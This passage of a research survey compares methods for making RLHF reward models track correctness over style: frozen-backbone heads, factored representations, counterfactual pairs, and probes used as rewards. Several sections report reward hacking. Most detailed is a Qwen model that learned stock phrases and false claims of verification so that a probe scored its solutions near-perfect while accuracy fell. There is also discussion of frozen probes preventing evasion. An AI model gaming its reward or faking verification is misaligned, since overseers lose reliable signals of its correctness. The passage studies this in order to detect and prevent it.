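SWIFT's labels and training data gave it an advantage over Skywork. To control for this, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned another reward model, EurusRM-7B, on the same datasets and model-written solutions. Averaged over the three models and over best-of-4, 16 and 64, the fine-tuned EurusRM-7B reached 51.1 percent on MATH, compared with 57.5 percent for SWIFT. On grade-school problems, it reached 88.4 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for SWIFT. The extra training data therefore explains little of SWIFT's lead on MATH, but could explain most of its lead on the easier problems.

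It is also unclear how much SWIFT's score depends on the mathematics in a solution. The tokens with the most extreme contributions to the score include numbers and mathematical symbols, but also "answer", "boxed" and the marker that ends a reply. A solution that never reaches a boxed answer is usually wrong, and a readout can detect the missing answer without checking the steps. Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT separately for each dataset and each model, so the results don't show whether its readout works in a new domain.

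### Refitting with the reward model's own labels

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, keep a reward model's backbone frozen during RLHF and update only its scoring head and a small added attention block, which brings in hidden states from the language model being trained. This resembles the proposed experiment in form, but the labels come from the reward model itself. For each prompt, the method labels the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring answer as rejected.

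If the reward model scores the Sydney answer highest, the update treats it as preferred and can reinforce the error. Huang and colleagues report that their method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 percent. A language model judges the answers in that benchmark, so the gain doesn't show that the head uses correctness better. The study shows that updating the head repeatedly takes little enough computation to do during RLHF, which would also be useful if the updates used verified labels.

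### Separating quality from style in the hidden state

Developers can also try to keep style away from the head while they train the reward model. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the top hidden state h into two shorter vectors. One, z₁, is meant to hold the causes of human preference, and the other, z₂, irrelevant properties such as length. The reward head is linear and receives only z₁. A second head tries to predict preferences from z₂, and the backbone learns to make it fail. Leaving out the terms that limit how much each vector can hold and that make the two together preserve h, the loss for the backbone is

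$$L = L_{\text{pref}}(z_1) - \lambda\, L_{\text{pref}}(z_2)$$

where both terms are Bradley-Terry losses and λ sets the strength of the second.

This loss separates features that predict the preference labels from features that don't, so it doesn't necessarily separate correctness from style. If annotators reward bold type, bold type helps to predict their choices, so the loss favours putting it in z₁. Correctness would end up in z₂ or be lost wherever it didn't help to predict the labels. The method can discard features that were irrelevant to the annotators, but the loss doesn't identify features that misled them.

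The experiments went better than this objection suggests. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of the preferred answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones in the training data. If they chose the answers independently, the phrase appeared on only one answer in 68 percent of pairs, and on the preferred one in 94 percent of those. At test time, it appeared equally often on both kinds of answer. A standard reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy on the original type of data compared with one trained on clean pairs, while the split model lost 1.7. The training loss does not explain why the split model lost so little, since the phrase predicted the training labels very well. The limit on how much z₁ can hold may have helped, but a short, predictive phrase should fit easily within that limit.

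On mathematics, the split raised accuracy on pairs of grade-school solutions from 75.5 to 81.7 percent, but lowered it on MATH pairs from 60.2 to 58.4 percent. However, RLHF with the split reward model raised the language model's own accuracy on MATH from 53.3 to 56.1 percent, while RLHF with the standard one lowered it to 50.1. A reward model that ranks fixed pairs slightly worse can therefore be better to train against, perhaps because it offers fewer shortcuts to exploit. Since Yang and colleagues trained the backbone too, the results can't show whether the improvement came from the head or from better hidden states.

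### Pairs that vary one thing at a time

Another approach changes the training pairs so that correctness and style no longer go together. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called CROME. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. For example, it could replace Canberra with Sydney in the hedged answer and label the original as better.

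Rewriting can change style by accident, because an answer with more facts is often longer. CROME therefore also pairs the answers with an unrelated question and labels them as a tie. Neither the Canberra nor the Sydney answer answers a question about baking bread, so any difference in their scores must come from something other than relevance to the question.

Tie labels move the two scores closer together, by an amount that depends on how much of the data is tied. Suppose annotators choose the more polished answer 55 percent of the time, which gives polish a weight of about 0.20. Adding an equal number of tied pairs with the same difference in polish lowers the average label to 52.5 percent and the weight to about 0.10, so the reward model still relies on polish, but half as much.

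If the backbone is also trained, the network could instead fit these ties by learning to ignore style only when an answer is irrelevant to the question, while still rewarding style in relevant answers. Testing it on style-opposed pairs whose answers are relevant to the question would show whether this happens.

Srivastava and colleagues report that CROME improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 percent, with gains of up to 13.2 percent on safety and 7.2 percent on reasoning. Better labels and cleaner contrasts can therefore improve a reward model without a new architecture. But for hard questions, the labels on factual rewrites are only as reliable as the language model that makes them. Training a head on CROME's pairs with the backbone frozen would show how much of the improvement needs better hidden states.

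### When the correctness readout becomes the reward

Passing the refitting experiment shows that a correctness head can rank a fixed set of answers well. In RLHF, the head also has to score kinds of answer that were not in its training data. Three projects have used a probe as a reward in this way, with very different results.

The oldest study is a Cambridge dissertation, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models* (Macijauskas, 2023). It builds a reward from a probe on UnifiedQA-v2, a question-answering model. Despite its title, it does not look for knowledge inside a preference-trained reward model. The probe takes the hidden states for "yes" and "no" as replies to whether a given text is truthful, and applies logistic regression to their difference. This is the same calculation as in Bradley-Terry training with a frozen backbone.

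The task was QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The probe on the 3-billion-parameter version reached an AUC of 0.940 when trained on correctness labels. An unsupervised probe, which used labels only to fix its scale and sign, reached 0.536, so Macijauskas used the supervised one. Reinforcement learning with the supervised probe as the reward raised the accuracy of one version of the language model Vicuna from 58.3 to 81.2 percent and of another from 69.0 to 87.0 percent.

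At first, Vicuna sometimes gave answers that were neither "yes" nor "no". The probe had not been trained on such text and gave it almost arbitrary rewards, many of them high, so these answers became more frequent. Macijauskas fixed this by giving every such answer a reward of −1. Training still broke down before completing one pass through the data, and the reported results come from checkpoints saved before the breakdown. With only two permitted answers, Vicuna also could not increase its reward through style.

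Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* applies probes to long factual answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT. Gemini 2.5, with web search, labeled claims in the model's answers as true or false, and Goodfire trained probes on these labels. One probe finds the claims in an answer, and another flags those that are probably false. The model then corrects or retracts the flagged claims, and two more probes score the corrections or retractions to produce the reward.

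After about 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of the reduction came from using the probes while the model was writing. Correcting early mistakes contributed 35 percentage points by keeping later claims from building on them, and repairing the flagged claims themselves contributed about 12.5. The trained model's own writing accounted for about 10. Goodfire also reports no loss on standard benchmarks and says the probes still worked on the trained model's hidden states.

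A Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), had the opposite result. It used Qwen2.5-0.5B and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target and a program can check every answer. A probe that read the hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning had an AUC of 0.982. Using the probe to choose among 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9 to 67.0 percent.

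When the probe's output was the only reward, the probe's score and the true accuracy stayed close together for about 30 steps, then diverged. By step 100, the average probe score had reached 0.99, while accuracy had fallen from 57 to 32 percent. In a second run from an earlier checkpoint, the probe's score rose just as high, but accuracy fell from the start.

The model had learned to write in a style that the probe associated with correct solutions. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven markers of that style, including "step by step" and claims to have verified the result. Before training against the probe, solutions with more markers were more often correct (a correlation of 0.32). By the end of the second run, the correlation had fallen to 0.03, and every solution contained at least three markers, compared with 15 percent of solutions from the model trained on the program's checks. One solution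 used all four numbers, as the puzzle requires, but reached 84 instead of the target, 25.

An AUC of 0.982 did not reveal this weakness because correct solutions in the probe's training data tended to have the rewarded style. A style-opposed test, which pairs plain correct solutions with wrong ones that contain the markers, could have exposed it. This is the main practical reason to include that test in the refitting experiment, even when a correctness head does well on ordinary held-out pairs.

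### Why the results differ

The table compares the three setups.

| | Gemma | Qwen | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the model in training | 12B | 0.5B | 7B |
| What the reward probe scores | Corrections and retractions of single claims | A whole solution | "Yes" or "no" |
| Network that the probe reads | Fixed copy of the starting model | Copy updated every round | Fixed, separate model |
| Effect on the model's own answers | About 10 percent fewer hallucinations | Accuracy down 25 points | Accuracy up 18 to 23 points |

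In the Gemma project, the copy of the model that reads the text never changes, so a given text always receives the same score and the model in training can raise its reward only by changing what it writes. In the Qwen project, the copy gets the latest weights every round, so the same text can get a higher score because its hidden state has changed. Neither project sent gradients through the probe, so they differ in whether training could change the probe's input for a fixed text.

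Goodfire credits the frozen copy with preventing the model from learning to evade the probes. But freezing might not have prevented the Qwen project's failure, because the misleading style was visible in the text and the probe had learned to reward it before training began. Scoring the final solutions with the original checkpoint would settle this. If they still scored near 0.99, the style alone would explain the failure. If their scores fell sharply, changes in the hidden states during training would be at least partly responsible.

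The room for style also depends on what the probe scores. A correction to a single claim is short, and separate probes score corrections and retractions. A complete solution leaves much more room for stock phrases. The models also differ in size, and the tasks differ in kind. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell which mattered most.

The contrast is smaller than it looks from the headline numbers, because most of Goodfire's 58 percent came from monitoring and correcting answers as the model wrote them. Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe also worked well when it was used only to choose among finished answers. In both projects, the probe helped more with selecting or correcting answers than as a training target.

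Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried multiplying the probe's output by the program's score. A wrong answer could then earn at most a tenth of the full reward, however convincing its style. Accuracy on the model's first answer was 61.1 percent, compared with 58.3 percent when they trained on the program's score alone, but the difference was not significant when they counted one solution per problem. The method also needs a program that can check the answer, so it can't help with open-ended tasks.
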